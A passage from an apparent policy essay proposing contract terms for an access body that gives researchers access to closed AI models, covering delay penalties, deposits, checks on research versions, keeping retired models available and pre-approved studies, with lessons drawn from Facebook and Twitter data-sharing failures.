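Deadlines need a penalty that falls on the company responsible. Suppose a member owes access to 30 approved teams, and each idle team costs its university $10,000 a month in salaries. A charge of $300,000 for each month of delay would roughly cover the loss. Facebook promised access in two months and took eighteen months longer, a delay that would bring the charge to $5.4 million. A charge based on the researchers' actual costs is also easier to enforce, because American and English courts can reject one that looks like a pure punishment.

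The access body should collect a deposit, since a company that has lost interest may not pay. In June 2025 an Australian industry group suspended X over unpaid membership fees, according to Information Age's *X suspended by Australian tech lobby over unpaid fees*. A deposit also protects researchers if a member is sold. A new owner normally inherits a company's contracts, but Twitter's researchers had no contract that obliged the company to keep supplying data. Their consortium collapsed within weeks, too quickly to negotiate a remedy after the first warning.

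Errors in what a company supplies are harder to spot than delays. Researchers didn't notice that users were missing from Facebook's data because they could see only the finished dataset. An access body could require each member to document how it set up the research version of its model, as Persily proposed for datasets, and could keep comparing that version's answers with those from an ordinary paid account.

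### Why models are harder to keep available than data

Researchers who have received a dataset can usually keep using it after the supplier loses interest. Twitter's older files stayed available after the staff had left, and a historian can still use Facebook's data to study the 2020 election. Researchers lose access to a closed model when the company disables their account, and they keep only the answers they have already collected. *Tobacco giants don't get to decide who does research on smoking*, from Rep. Bill Foster's office, recounts how Facebook cut off the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements in August 2021. An AI developer could do the same to a research team overnight, and other scientists could then no longer repeat the team's experiments.

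The contract should therefore require a member that leaves to keep approved accounts open until their studies end, except in a security emergency. It should also let researchers keep and share the answers they have collected, with dangerous details removed. Neither term would help if a company shut down a model, so the body could ask members to keep retired models running for researchers for a year or two. That would take up computers that could otherwise serve customers, and the body might have to pay for them.

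Models also lose their value to researchers much faster than data does. With a delay like Facebook's twenty months, researchers who applied in April 2025 to study OpenAI's newly released o3 would have started work in December 2026, long after newer models had replaced it. Even the drug platform's average wait of 5.5 months would be too long. If a model remains its developer's best for six months, a team that applied on launch day would have about two weeks to study it before it was replaced.

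Models are easier to share in one respect. Facebook's lawyers worried mostly about the privacy of the people in the data, but researchers can query a model without needing anyone's personal records. The main risks are theft and misuse, which a developer can reduce by limiting and monitoring accounts.

The access body can also avoid much of the delay by approving a study before the model exists. The university team that tests long conversations could get three years' permission to run its experiment on each member's newest model. Every launch would start a new round of the study without another application, and the results would show whether safeguards were improving from one model to the next.
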